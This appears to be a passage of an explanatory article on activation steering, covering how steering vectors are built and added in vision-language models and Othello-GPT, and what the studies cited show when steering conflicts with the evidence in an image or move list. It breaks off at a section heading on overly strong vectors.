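# What models do when activation steering contradicts the evidence in their input

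## What steering is, and when it conflicts with the input

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal activity while it runs. The experimenter adds a vector, usually one that stands for a concept or a behaviour, to the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and leaves the weights and the input unchanged. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this to models that take a picture and a question and answer in text. One picture shows a wooden bowl of bananas, peaches and plums, with a plate of strawberries and a glass of water in front of it, and the unsteered model's description lists these things. When the experimenters added the vector for "fish", the model still described all the fruit, but it described the glass as containing "what appears to be a fish", or possibly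 just an artistic representation of one.

If a model is steered toward the concept of a fish while it processes a photograph with no fish in it, its internal state conflicts with its input. Researchers can use cases like this to test whether the model reports the injected concept as fact, follows the evidence, mixes the two or stops making sense.

Much steering creates no such disagreement. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered models towards using many emoji or mentioning coffee while answering generic questions. A question about calming evening habits does not settle whether the reply should contain emoji. A conflict requires evidence, meaning something in the input that bears on the same point as the vector, such as an image, a retrieved passage, a request or a set of examples.

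### From picture to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of typically a few thousand numbers for each position in the sequence. Dozens of layers process these vectors in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at a position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Steering works because a vector that an experimenter adds at, for example, layer 20 takes the same form as that layer's own output, and every later layer can read it.

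Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. Each position computes a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query and another's key determines how much weight the other position gets, and the weighted sum of the values goes into the residual stream at the querying position. In a model that generates text from left to right, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. An answer can therefore draw on an earlier image but cannot change what the image's positions hold.

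A vision-language model (VLM) puts the picture into the same sequence as the words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the common design. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector and refines these vectors with its own attention layers. A projector then maps the results into the language model's vector space, where they become image tokens. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell et al., 2026) studies three models that turn a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into 256 image tokens, a 16-by-16 grid in which each token represents a square of 28 by 28 pixels. The language model then handles these tokens much as it handles text.

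The later positions read the image mainly within a limited range of layers. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found across ten VLMs that most of the transfer happens through attention in the middle and later layers, and that the content of the question reaches the end of the prompt before the content of the image does. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, put the transfer earlier in LLaVA-NeXT, where setting all image tokens to zero after layer 12 hardly changed how coherent the model's descriptions were. That is a lenient test, since a coherent description can still be wrong about the picture. For the larger Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, traced the picture's influence on the reports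 they studied to what the text positions read between layers 15 and 25. The exact range evidently depends on the model and the measure, but a vector added to the image tokens after that range can do little to change the output.

### The formulas, with numbers

In its basic form steering is one addition:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at some layer and position, v is the steering vector, and α is the strength. Suppose the stream had only three orthogonal dimensions, representing fruit, table and fish. After the model processes the picture, h at one position might be (4, 3, 0), and the fish vector v might be (0, 0, 2). With α = 1, h + αv is (4, 3, 2), and with α = 3 it is (4, 3, 6), which makes fish the largest entry.

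Adding the steering vector leaves the fruit entry at 4 but reduces its share of the vector's length. This matters because each layer rescales the stream before reading it. The fruit entry's share was 0.80 at the start and is 0.51 at α = 3. At α = 15 the vector is (4, 3, 30) and the share is down to 0.13. The table entry's share has shrunk too, and in a real model so has the share of everything else in the stream, including whatever the model needs to produce a grammatical sentence. Deng and colleagues give much the same explanation for the breakdown they expect at extreme steering strengths.

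Other studies scale the addition to the activation's own size:

h ← h + α‖h‖v

The symbol ‖h‖ means the length of h, and v now has length 1. In the toy case ‖h‖ is 5, so α = 0.2 adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 and gives (4, 3, 1). The reason for the scaling shows up in the lengths that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured in Gemma-3-27B, at the positions where the answer begins:

| Layer | Length of h | Length of unscaled v | Unscaled v at α = 1, as a share of h | Length added by the scaled formula at α = 0.2 |
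|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 16,343 | 289 | 1.8% | 3,269 |
| 37 | 51,617 | 4,064 | 7.9% | 10,323 |
| 41 | 51,138 | 5,784 | 11.3% | 10,228 |

With the basic formula, steering at α = 1 is weak at layer 21 and six times as strong, relative to the residual stream, at layer 41. The scaled formula makes α comparable across layers within one model, but not across models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B needed an α about five times larger than Gemma-3-27B because its residual stream is composed differently.

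Savietto and colleagues overwrite one concept with another. They measure how much of concept A a vector contains, remove that amount, and add the same amount of concept B. Swapping fruit for fish turns (4, 3, 0) into (0, 3, 4), which leaves no fruit component.

### Building the vector

All of this assumes that "fish" corresponds to a direction. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) calls this idea the linear representation hypothesis. It finds good support for the weak form, that some concepts are directions, and much less for the claim that all concepts are. Models also seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so directions overlap and steering along one disturbs others.

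The most common way to make a steering vector is to take a difference of means. To get a vector for "fish", an experimenter runs the model on inputs with and without fish, averages the activations in each group and subtracts the second average from the first. Deng and colleagues, who used 100 pairs of images for each concept, justify this method by assuming that the model detects fish through a weighted sum of its activations, with unknown weights. Any weighted sum that beats a constant guess must on average score the fish images higher than the others, so its weights must point at least partly along the difference of means. Adding that difference therefore raises the fish score whatever the weights are, and no other direction is guaranteed to do so. The proof depends on the assumption of linearity and does not address side effects.

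The choice of subtracted group affects whether adding the steering vector also removes evidence in the input. Deng and colleagues subtracted images that lacked the object. Rajaram and colleagues subtracted the average for the class shown in the test image. In the toy example, that is closer to v = (−2, 0, 2), which turns (4, 3, 0) into (2, 3, 2), so adding the vector removes half the evidence.

Computing a class centroid doesn't require an opposite concept. Savietto and colleagues averaged the image-token vectors from many pictures of red shapes, for example, then subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1. They also trained classifiers to detect each colour and steered with the directions the classifiers learned. In two of the three models, the classifier directions almost never changed the reported colour, while the centroids usually did. A direction that lets a classifier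 detect a concept is not necessarily one the model uses.

With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can find directions without choosing the concept in advance. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature, or latent, has a direction that it adds to the rebuilt activation. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual formula for the steering vector, which multiplies that direction by the latent's highest activation during training and by α. This keeps the vector at a size the model has already produced. Rajaram and colleagues switched on a water-related latent at every image token of a picture of a cannon on dry land, and the model described a moat.

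The quality of the steering vector limits what any conflict experiment can show. If a steered model follows the evidence in its input, the evidence may be strong or the vector may be poor. Ye and colleagues held the steering method fixed and varied only the text the model read and whether they took the activation at the text's last position or averaged it over all positions. Vectors read at the last position of a prompt that asks for the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, against 20% for vectors averaged over answers that already display it.

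### Where the vector enters

An experimenter can add the vector at the positions that hold the evidence. For a picture, these are the image tokens, and the picture affects the answer only through them. If steering replaces fruit with fish in these tokens before later positions read them, nothing elsewhere in the model contradicts the fish. The vector and the picture then no longer conflict, and a model that reports fish is correctly reading the altered contents. Adding the vector without overwriting the tokens is a milder case, because later positions can still read some of the fruit. The vector must also work at the positions where it is added. Rajaram et al. and Khezresmaeilzadeh et al. both found that directions built from text had no more effect at image tokens than random ones, whereas directions built from images worked.

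Adding the vector where the model writes its answer leaves the image tokens unchanged, because information only travels forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did this in Gemma-3-27B, at the four tokens that open the model's turn and at every token it then generated. If the vector is added in an early layer, later layers can still bring in information about fruit from the image tokens, alongside the fish that the vector added. If it is added after the layers where this transfer happens, the information about fruit is already there. In both cases, the activations contain both fruit and fish, which conflict.

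However, a model can retain evidence without using it in its answer, even when no steering is applied. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed three VLMs pictures of animals doctored to have the wrong number of legs, and the models almost always got them wrong. The researchers then used a decoder trained only on ordinary photographs to reconstruct the pictures from the last layer's image tokens. Human annotators found the altered leg count in 93% to 98% of the reconstructions.

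That gap suggests steering along a direction that carries no content but sets which source the answer follows. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave language models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, and asked for the capital of France. They found a single direction, in one layer, along which one value makes the model answer from the passage and another makes it answer from parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. To steer, they fix the stream's value along that direction and leave the rest unchanged. Although the direction encodes neither London nor Paris, steering along it can still work against the evidence by making the model ignore a passage it would otherwise have followed. Li and colleagues found the same kind of direction for images.

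### Telling the outcomes apart

When steering conflicts with the input, a model can adopt the injected concept and state it as fact where the input contradicts it. If the input does not support the statement, the experimenter has induced a hallucination. The model can also keep to the evidence and answer as it would have without steering. Or it can blend the two. When Rajaram and colleagues steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which is outdoors like the farm and involves food like the pizza. The fish in the water glass is also a blend, since it appeared in the one place in the picture where a fish could be. Finally, the output can become incoherent, repetitive or malformed, in which case it supports neither the injected concept nor the evidence.

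Scoring rules often merge these outcomes. The automated judge in Deng and colleagues' study marks an injection as a success if the concept is clearly present, so adoption and blending both count as successes. It marks an injection as a failure if the concept is missing or the text is nonsense, so the failures include both models that held to the evidence and models that broke down. Rajaram and colleagues score coherence and steering separately, which at least isolates the breakdowns.

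Interpreting a steering result requires several controls. A run with no injection gives the base rate of error, a random vector of equal length shows the effect of disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction, and the vector for an unrelated concept shows whether the effect depends on the content. An experiment by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues shows why all of these are needed. They asked Gemma-3-27B whether photographs contained an object that was not there. It said yes for 7% of the photographs without steering and for 12% to 19% when they injected the vector for that object. Random directions and unrelated concepts caused similar changes, so the increase does not by itself show that the model adopted the injected concept. Matching the lengths is an imperfect control, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts.

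The remaining control is a sweep of strengths, because testing a single value of α can lead to almost any conclusion. In the same model, steering at a relative strength of 0.1 usually went unreported, while 0.4 and above could break the answer format. Deng and colleagues found that success rose as α went from 0.1 to 1, but collapsed at α = 5 when they injected in the final layers. A sweep also makes it tempting to report only the best setting. Ye and colleagues do this openly, to measure the most a vector can achieve. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose their layer and strength using 50 concepts and then tested on 100 others, which better shows how steering affects concepts it wasn't tuned for.

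## Overwriting the encoded input: a red rose reported as blue, and an edited game board

An early experiment that set a model's internal state against its input used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it encloses a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from 20 million randomly played games. The model received only the names of squares, not the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

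### An edited board against the list of moves

To check whether the model computed the board along the way, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The researchers then edited the encoded board by adjusting the activation vector at the last move, in small steps, until the probe's output for one chosen disc switched to the opposite colour. The list of moves stayed the same and still implied the original colour.

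Switching one disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board allowed ten moves, for example, the researchers took the model's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing. Across 1,000 test cases, predictions that ignored the edit would have averaged 2.68 errors, while the model's predictions after the edit averaged 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the edited board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

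Unreachable boards are a stronger test than reachable ones. An edit to a reachable board might only make the activations resemble those of another game, which the model could then continue as usual. No game produces an unreachable board, so the later layers must have computed the legal moves from the edited squares. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found the same with newly trained models. On their scale, −1 means that the predictions fit the original board and +1 that they fit the edited one. Edits with a linear probe scored +0.79 on reachable boards and +0.84 on unreachable ones. But in a variant where players may place a disc next to any of their own, the only editing method that worked scored lower on unreachable boards (+0.61) than on reachable ones (+0.78).

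The moves still had some influence. In one example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues switched the colour of the disc on C4 in the fifth layer, but by the sixth layer the probe gave its true colour again. The edit held only when they repeated it in later layers, and editing five layers in a row worked best. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explain in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that editing a single layer worked less well because the researchers had changed only the last position, so later layers could still draw on the original board from all the earlier positions.

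If that explanation is right, a single edit should be enough once the model has stopped reading the earlier moves. Brodjian and colleagues' results fit this. They edited a single layer, again at the last position, and succeeded around the fourth and fifth of eight layers. When they blocked the last two layers from reading earlier positions, the model's prediction loss, normally about 2.03, rose by only 0.013. Blocking the fifth and all later layers raised it by more than 0.25. So the model has taken in most of the information it uses from the moves by about the fifth layer. Edits from the sixth layer onwards also failed, probably because the model had already begun using the board to choose a move.

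Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that vector addition can also edit the board encoded in Othello-GPT. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so a black disc counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, while probes for black and white reached at most 75%. The
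 poor performance of linear probes had earlier suggested that the board did not correspond to simple directions. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction, which erases a disc, cut them from 2.73 to 0.02. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, use the same method on several versions of the game, but caution that it may not be necessary to steer all eight layers.

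### Moving the red into blue

Savietto and colleagues applied this kind of edit to photographs. In their opening example, Qwen2.5-VL describes a red rose. After they swap red for blue in the image tokens, the model describes a blue rose just as fluently.

The swap formula, applied to each image token h, is:

h′ = h − (h·a)a + (h·a)b

Here a is the direction for red and b the direction for blue, both of length 1. The dot product h·a measures how much of h lies along the red direction.

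Suppose the space has two dimensions, with red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), and a token on a petal is (5, 1). Subtracting its red component of 5 leaves (0, 1), and adding 5 units of blue gives (0, 6). A token on a leaf might be (0.5, 1), which the same formula turns into (0, 1.5). The petal becomes strongly blue and the leaf hardly changes, because the token's own red component sets the size of each edit, so nobody has to choose a strength.

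A fixed vector cannot do this. Subtracting 5 units of red and adding 5 of blue everywhere would also turn the petal into (0, 6), but the leaf would become (−4.5, 6), as blue as the petal and with a negative red value. Researchers using fixed vectors can avoid this damage by editing only some tokens, as *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does when it removes or replaces a concept in selected patches.

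The swap removes all the red only if the two directions are at right angles. If b were (0.6, 0.8), the petal would become (3, 5), which still has a red component of 3. In general, the leftover red is the original red component multiplied by a·b, the overlap between the directions. Savietto and colleagues found that this overlap shrinks steadily as two hues move apart, up to a quarter of the colour wheel. A swap from red to orange should therefore leave more red than a swap from red to yellow.

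### The two tests and their scores

For the colour test, the researchers collected 60 photographs, ten for each of six colours, each showing one main object. They asked for the object's colour in one word, kept the cases where the model answered correctly, and asked again while swapping the true colour for each of the other five. This gave up to 300 swaps per model. A swap succeeded if the model named the new colour. Answering with a shade such as "lime" counted as a failure, so the scores may be slightly too low.

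The vectors came from computer-drawn shapes on a white background, with one shade per colour. They still worked on real objects in varied light, so they probably capture something general about how the models encode colour.

A one-word answer can hardly express a blend of the original and steered content, and it doesn't show whether the swap damaged the rest of the picture. A stricter test on drawn images addresses both problems. Each image contained an object A, such as a red square, and a control object C, but no object B, such as a blue triangle. No two of these shared a colour or shape, and up to 40 other objects filled the scene. The researchers used steering to swap A for B and asked about each object in turn. The model succeeded only if it answered that B was present, A was absent and C was still there. The researchers used only images where the unsteered model had answered correctly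 about both the original and a second image containing B instead of A. Without steering, the model always reports A and denies B on these images, so its success rate is zero by construction.

| Test | How they built the vector | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, photographs | Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| | Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| | Regularised probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
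| Colour and shape, drawings | Centroid | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| | Probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| | Regularised probe | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |

The regularised probes keep only the part of each probe's direction that lies along the main axes of variation across all the probes.

With centroids, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 passed the strict test about three times in four, which means they reported the injected object, dropped the original and kept the rest of the scene. A model failed whether it still reported the original object, reported both objects or lost track of the rest of the scene, so we cannot tell from InternVL2.5's score of 35.9% which of these usually happened.

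### Whether a conflict remains

The photograph shows a red rose, but in most cases the model names whichever colour the researchers chose. Whether these scores mean that steering overrode the evidence depends on what information about the photograph was left in the model when it produced the answer.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg explain that everything after a given layer of a transformer depends only on the vectors at all positions in that layer. If an edit covers all of them, later layers cannot recover the original information. The Othello edits changed only one position, so later layers could restore the true board from the others. Savietto and colleagues edited all 256 image tokens at the output of the projector, before the language model had processed any of them. The only other positions held the text of the question, which asks about the colour but does not give it, so the language model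 never received the unedited picture.

Answering "blue" is then a correct reading of the altered tokens. The 84.7% to 95.7% success rates measure how well the swap replaces one colour with another, not how often an injected concept overrides evidence that is still available.

In another experiment by Brodjian and colleagues, the evidence did remain in the input. They trained a model on a simple simulation of two discs drifting across a plane. At each step the model receives one frame, a single row of pixels, and predicts the next. The researchers overwrote the model's activations at the latest step to move one disc. In 32 test cases the next prediction largely showed the disc in its new place, scoring +0.61 on the scale from −1 to +1. One step later the score was −0.63, because the model had read the original frames again, all but the newest of which showed the disc on its old path. When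 the researchers rewrote the earlier frames to match the edit, the disc stayed in its new place.

Some trace of the true colour may survive Savietto and colleagues' swap. Overlapping directions leave a remainder, and the model may encode part of the colour in ways that no single direction captures. The object's shape is also a clue, because the language model has learned that lemons, for example, are usually yellow. Training a new probe on the swapped tokens could test whether the original colour is recoverable. When the swap used centroids, whatever remained was usually too weak to change the answer.

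### Why a failed swap says little about the evidence

The probes' 3.7% in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 doesn't show that evidence in the picture prevents steering, because the probe and centroid swaps differed only in their vectors. Evidence strong enough to block the probe swaps should have blocked the centroid swaps too.

The probes detected colours in new drawings with at least 99.6% accuracy in all three models, so they did not fail because they could not recognise colours. Detection accuracy may even be a misleading guide to steering. For the colour-and-shape test on Qwen2.5-VL, Savietto and colleagues also trained a simpler probe that averages over all image tokens. It detected the objects less accurately than the standard probe (88.3% against 99.9%), yet its directions passed the strict test 53.5% of the time, while the standard probe's never did.

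*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains the difference with two terms from neuroscience. A probe finds a filter, the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, while a difference of means finds a pattern, the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. A filter favours the most reliable cue, even if it is tiny.

Suppose that red tokens differ from others on average by 4 units in one dimension and 1 unit in a second. The first dimension also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 4, while the second has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives (4/16, 1/0.01), or (0.25, 100), so it relies almost entirely on the second dimension. This probe detects red very well, but if a petal token has a red component of (4, 1), a swap along the probe's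 direction removes about 1 unit from the second dimension and leaves the 4 units in the first. A language model that gets colour mostly from the first dimension will still answer "red".

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured this gap in three text models. They compared directions at equal side effects on unrelated text, so that no direction could appear stronger just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness, the direction that detected the concept best had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference-of-means direction. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, so a probe direction can work for steering, but it has to be tested.

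Centroids can fail as well. Savietto and colleagues tried the same swap on the shapes of objects in photographs, and success fell to 19.7% for Qwen2.5-VL, 1.1% for InternVL2.5 and 25.8% for Gemma 3. Success also depended on the original shape. Qwen2.5-VL gave the new shape in 86% of swaps starting from a star but in 1% of those starting from a square. Savietto and colleagues suspect that drawn shapes are too unlike the shapes of real objects. The swap formula would make this worse, because a direction that matches real squares poorly yields a small h·a, which makes the edit small.

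Edits can fail for reasons other than a bad vector. In one of Brodjian and colleagues' Othello variants, discs never change colour and each square always receives a disc of the same colour. Probes decoded this board perfectly, but every attempt to switch a disc failed. The model did not need to represent colour separately from position, so it probably had no separate colour representation to edit. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a different obstacle in a language model that answers medical questions. Erasing a direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the model used the information along it, but steering with fixed vectors did not correct the model's errors. The paper attributes this to the direction being entangled with other computations the task needs.

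Researchers can attribute a steering vector's failure to contradictory evidence in the input only if the same vector works when the input leaves the matter open. The probe directions never met that condition.

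## Adding an absent object to a picture and removing a visible one

When researchers swap red for blue in every image token, the language model receives no evidence that the rose was red, so nothing in its input contradicts the blue. Deng and colleagues left more of the evidence in place. They took each steering vector from the last position of the prompt, after the picture and the question, and their formula adds it back at that position. If their code follows the formula, the image tokens still encode the original picture, and the model can still use them as it generates its answer.

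### Four kinds of concept

The study covers six VLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters: two sizes of Gemma 3, two of Qwen3-VL, and one each of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. The researchers built vectors for four kinds of concept. For an object such as a candle, they paired photographs that contained it with edited copies that lacked it. For a visual style, they paired ordinary pictures with stylised versions. For emotions and abstract concepts, which cannot be paired as closely, they contrasted sets of pictures, such as sadness with contentment or peace with war.

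They then steered at α = 1, one layer at a time, and tested 5,000 samples. The language model GPT-4o read the descriptions with and without steering, and the success rate is the share of steered descriptions in which it judged the concept clearly present.

They also measured how steering changed the logit of the concept's word. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts all the scores into probabilities. The study reports a ratio called the logit boost:

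logit boost = e^(steered logit) / e^(unsteered logit)

These ratios grow exponentially with the change in the logit, so a rise of 10 gives a boost of about 22,000 and a rise of 50 gives about 5 × 10²¹. The last column of this table converts the published boosts back into logit changes. All figures come from the layer where the measure peaked.

| Kind of concept | Average success rate | Lowest and highest model | Change in the word's logit |
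|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.754 | 0.556 to 0.900 | +6 to +20 |
| Objects | 0.587 | 0.395 to 0.647 | +17 to +50 |
| Visual styles | 0.257 | 0.118 to 0.562 | +2 to +25 |
| Abstract concepts | 0.253 | 0.160 to 0.360 | −9 to +17 |

Objects mostly got the largest boosts, yet emotions succeeded more often. This can happen because a word's probability depends on how its logit compares with those of all the other words. If steering raised every logit by 20, every word would get a boost of 485 million, but the model's output would stay the same. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, abstract concepts got a slightly larger boost than objects, although Deng and colleagues treat the boosts as evidence that objects work like forceful switches while abstract concepts have little effect.

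The smaller Gemma 3 shows the opposite mismatch. Its logits for abstract words fell by 9 even at the best layer, yet the judge found the concept in 30% of descriptions. The judge probably accepted other words, since it was instructed to also credit words "highly related" to the concept. In one published example, a model steered towards "ancient" described a cat as "majestic" without using the word "ancient".

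Deng and colleagues also found that steering towards objects succeeded in only a few layers, while steering towards abstract concepts had a weaker effect across many. They conclude that models store objects locally and abstract concepts across the network. A lenient judge could produce part of this pattern, because it would count some descriptions as successes whichever layer the researchers steered. The results for styles fit this explanation, since the three models with the lowest success rates also had the most even spread across layers.

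### Why a mood succeeds more often than an object

Most photographs fit more than one mood. Without steering, a model called a picture of a butterfly on a plant "peaceful and vibrant". Steered towards sadness, it described a lone butterfly clinging to a fading flower, and steered towards anger, it compared the butterfly to a pest infesting a weed. Both descriptions still included a butterfly on a plant. Whether a picture contains a fish, however, is not open to interpretation.

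The prompts differed too. For emotions, the researchers asked the model to describe the "emotional atmosphere" of the image, so it had to name a mood and the vector only had to change which one. For objects, they asked for a concise description, which gives the model no reason to mention an extra object. The gap between 0.754 and 0.587 therefore mixes the effect of the concept with that of the prompt.

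The scoring may widen the gap further. If the unsteered description already expressed the concept, the judge could still count the steered one as a success. For example, a butterfly picture can easily seem happy without steering. Deng and colleagues don't report the success rate at zero steering strength, which would show how often this happens.

But compatibility with the scene can't fully explain the results. Peace and wisdom contradict a typical photograph no more than sadness does, yet steering toward abstract concepts succeeded only a quarter of the time. The vectors for these concepts may be worse. The researchers collected the images by searching a stock-photo site for a keyword and its antonym, and pictures tagged "wisdom" may have little in common beyond the tag.

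The object vectors seem to capture their objects. Adding the vector changed the logit of the object's word 88% to 98% as much as showing the object did, depending on the model. But a concise description can leave out objects that are in the picture, and the study does not report how often the unsteered models did so, so we cannot tell whether 0.587 is far below the figure for a real object.

### A fish in the water glass

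In both published examples of object steering, the model's output blends the steering with the picture. In one, the fruit picture, the steered model described "what appears to be a fish" in the water glass.

The other picture shows the bell of a brass instrument from above, which the unsteered model identified as "likely a trumpet or trombone". After the researchers injected "flower", the model described the opening as shaped like a blooming metallic flower and the rings of reflected light as layers of golden petals. It concluded that the object appeared to be "an artistic sculpture fusing a horn with a floral design". Unlike the fish, which was added to an otherwise unchanged scene, the flower changed how the model identified the main object. The model kept the horn's visible features and invented a sculpture that would explain both the brass and the petals.

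Steering that raises the odds of one word by the same factor everywhere could still make the word appear where it fits. Suppose that the unsteered odds of writing "fish" are 1 to 10,000 after "a glass containing" and 1 to 10 million after "a bowl filled with". If steering multiplies the odds by 10,000, they become even for the glass and 1 to 1,000 for the bowl. The model is much more likely to put the fish in the glass because "fish" was already more likely there before steering. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input, so once it has mentioned a fish, it has to continue with a sentence that makes sense of one.

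Both steered descriptions hedge where the injected concept conflicts with the picture, which suggests that the evidence still affected the wording. But the unsteered descriptions hedge too, with "likely a trumpet or trombone" and a bowl that "appears to be on a wooden table". To find out whether the conflict causes hedging, someone would have to count hedges in many descriptions with and without steering.

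Injecting something into a description may also leave the model's reasoning unchanged. Deng and colleagues used figures with and without auxiliary lines, the extra lines people draw to solve geometry problems, to make a vector for such lines. Adding the vector raised the logits of relationship words such as "parallel" but not of action words such as "connect". The models then constructed an auxiliary line at most 15.3% of the time, and accuracy hardly improved.

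### Captions that have to name the object

Counting only captions that name the object avoids relying on the lenient judge. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs while injecting vectors for objects that were absent according to the photographs' labels. No caption named the absent object when the model ran without steering, with a random vector, or with the vector for an unrelated concept.

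| Where they added the object's vector | Strength α | Captions naming the object |
|---|---|---|
| Answer positions | 0.2 | 5% |
| Answer positions | 0.4 | 42% |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | 0.2 | 87% |

Deng and colleagues report a 64% success rate for the same model. Their judge was more lenient, but they also used the best layer, image-derived vectors and longer descriptions, so the scoring alone may not explain the difference from 5% or 42%.

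The 87% is easier to understand because editing the image tokens alters the evidence that the model describes in its caption. But the same injections barely changed the model's answers when the researchers asked it directly whether the object was there.

*Concepts Are Distributions* (Bhattacharjee, 2026) tested a more local edit on 150 photographs. The edit changed only the image tokens covering one object, before LLaVA-1.5-7B's projector processed them. Automatic scoring required the caption to name the new object, and human annotators agreed with the score on 148 of 150 captions from the main method.

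The best single direction inserted the object in 32.0% of captions. Overwriting the tokens with copies of the object's average activation inserted it in 2.0%. Transplanting the tokens of a real object from another photograph inserted it in 50.0%, so a caption can easily omit an object even when its real activations are present.

Bhattacharjee attributes the failures to missing variation, because copies of one vector lack the structured differences among the tokens covering a real giraffe. The paper's own method therefore draws a different vector for each position from a distribution with the concept's average and its four main directions of variation, and it succeeded 59.3% of the time. In one example, the method replaced the tokens of a truck on a snowy street, and the model reported three giraffes standing there, without hedging such as "appears to be". When the researcher only added the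 giraffe direction to the same tokens, the model mentioned a red car.

The 87% in Gemma-3-27B also came from a single direction, so one direction can sometimes be enough. That experiment used a different model and edited all the image tokens, much deeper in the network. Bhattacharjee also tuned the competing methods to preserve at least 35% of the rest of the caption's content, which ruled out settings that insert an object by erasing the scene. Replacing all 576 image tokens with draws from the distribution raised success to 68.0% but preserved only 1.9% of the other content.

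Direct questions gave a different result in LLaVA-1.5 than in Gemma-3-27B. When asked whether the object to be added was present, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes for 2.0% of photographs before the edit and 88.0% after it. It answered yes about an unrelated absent object for only 5.3%. For 49 photographs, the model confirmed the new object even though its caption had omitted it. The yes-or-no answers may have changed here because replacing tokens removes local evidence that adding a vector leaves in place, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

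### White images, noise and "visual verification"

Deng and colleagues also tested whether injecting an object works without a scene. They compared natural pictures that lacked the object with plain white images and random noise. Natural pictures gave the highest success rate. White images raised the object's logit the most, but the model rarely mentioned the object. Noise produced more mentions than white images did, even though it raised the logit less.

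They attribute this to a "visual verification mechanism" in the language model. On this account, the vector strongly activates the object's word, but the model suppresses the word because it finds nothing in the white image to support it. Noise contains textures that the model can mistake for an object. The researchers conclude that models have some inherent resistance to making things up without evidence.

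If the model checked for evidence of a fish, though, the fruit picture should also fail the check, because none of its plentiful detail is a fish. Yet natural pictures produced the most mentions, so mentions may depend on whether the description has a place for the object. A description of a white image is likely to be short and to list no glasses or bowls. Deng and colleagues similarly say that the injected concept needs a suitable slot in the sentence, but a shortage of slots would reduce mentions even if the model checked nothing.

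They did not test the mechanism directly. They could have stopped the answer positions from reading the image tokens to see whether mentions on white images increased. They could also have compared descriptions of equal length, or asked the model whether the object was present. The last test matters because a model can leave an object out of its description and still confirm it when asked, as Bhattacharjee's 49 photographs show.

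Models sometimes describe injected content even when the picture is blank. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, gave Gemma 3 and InternVL3 white images and added SAE features inside the vision encoder. When asked what they saw, the models often described the concept that the feature stood for. Black images and noise gave similar results. The models could still have been checking their answers against the image, because the injected feature reached the image tokens, where a check would have found it. Injection at the answer positions is a closer comparison, and Gemma-3-27B sometimes reported a concept injected there as visible in a plain grey image.

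The giraffe example also counts against another version of the claim, that the model rejects objects that do not suit the scene. When Bhattacharjee placed the edited square at random, the new object still appeared in 47.3% of captions. If the image tokens encode an object strongly enough, the model can report it even in an unlikely setting.

### When the vector is too strong

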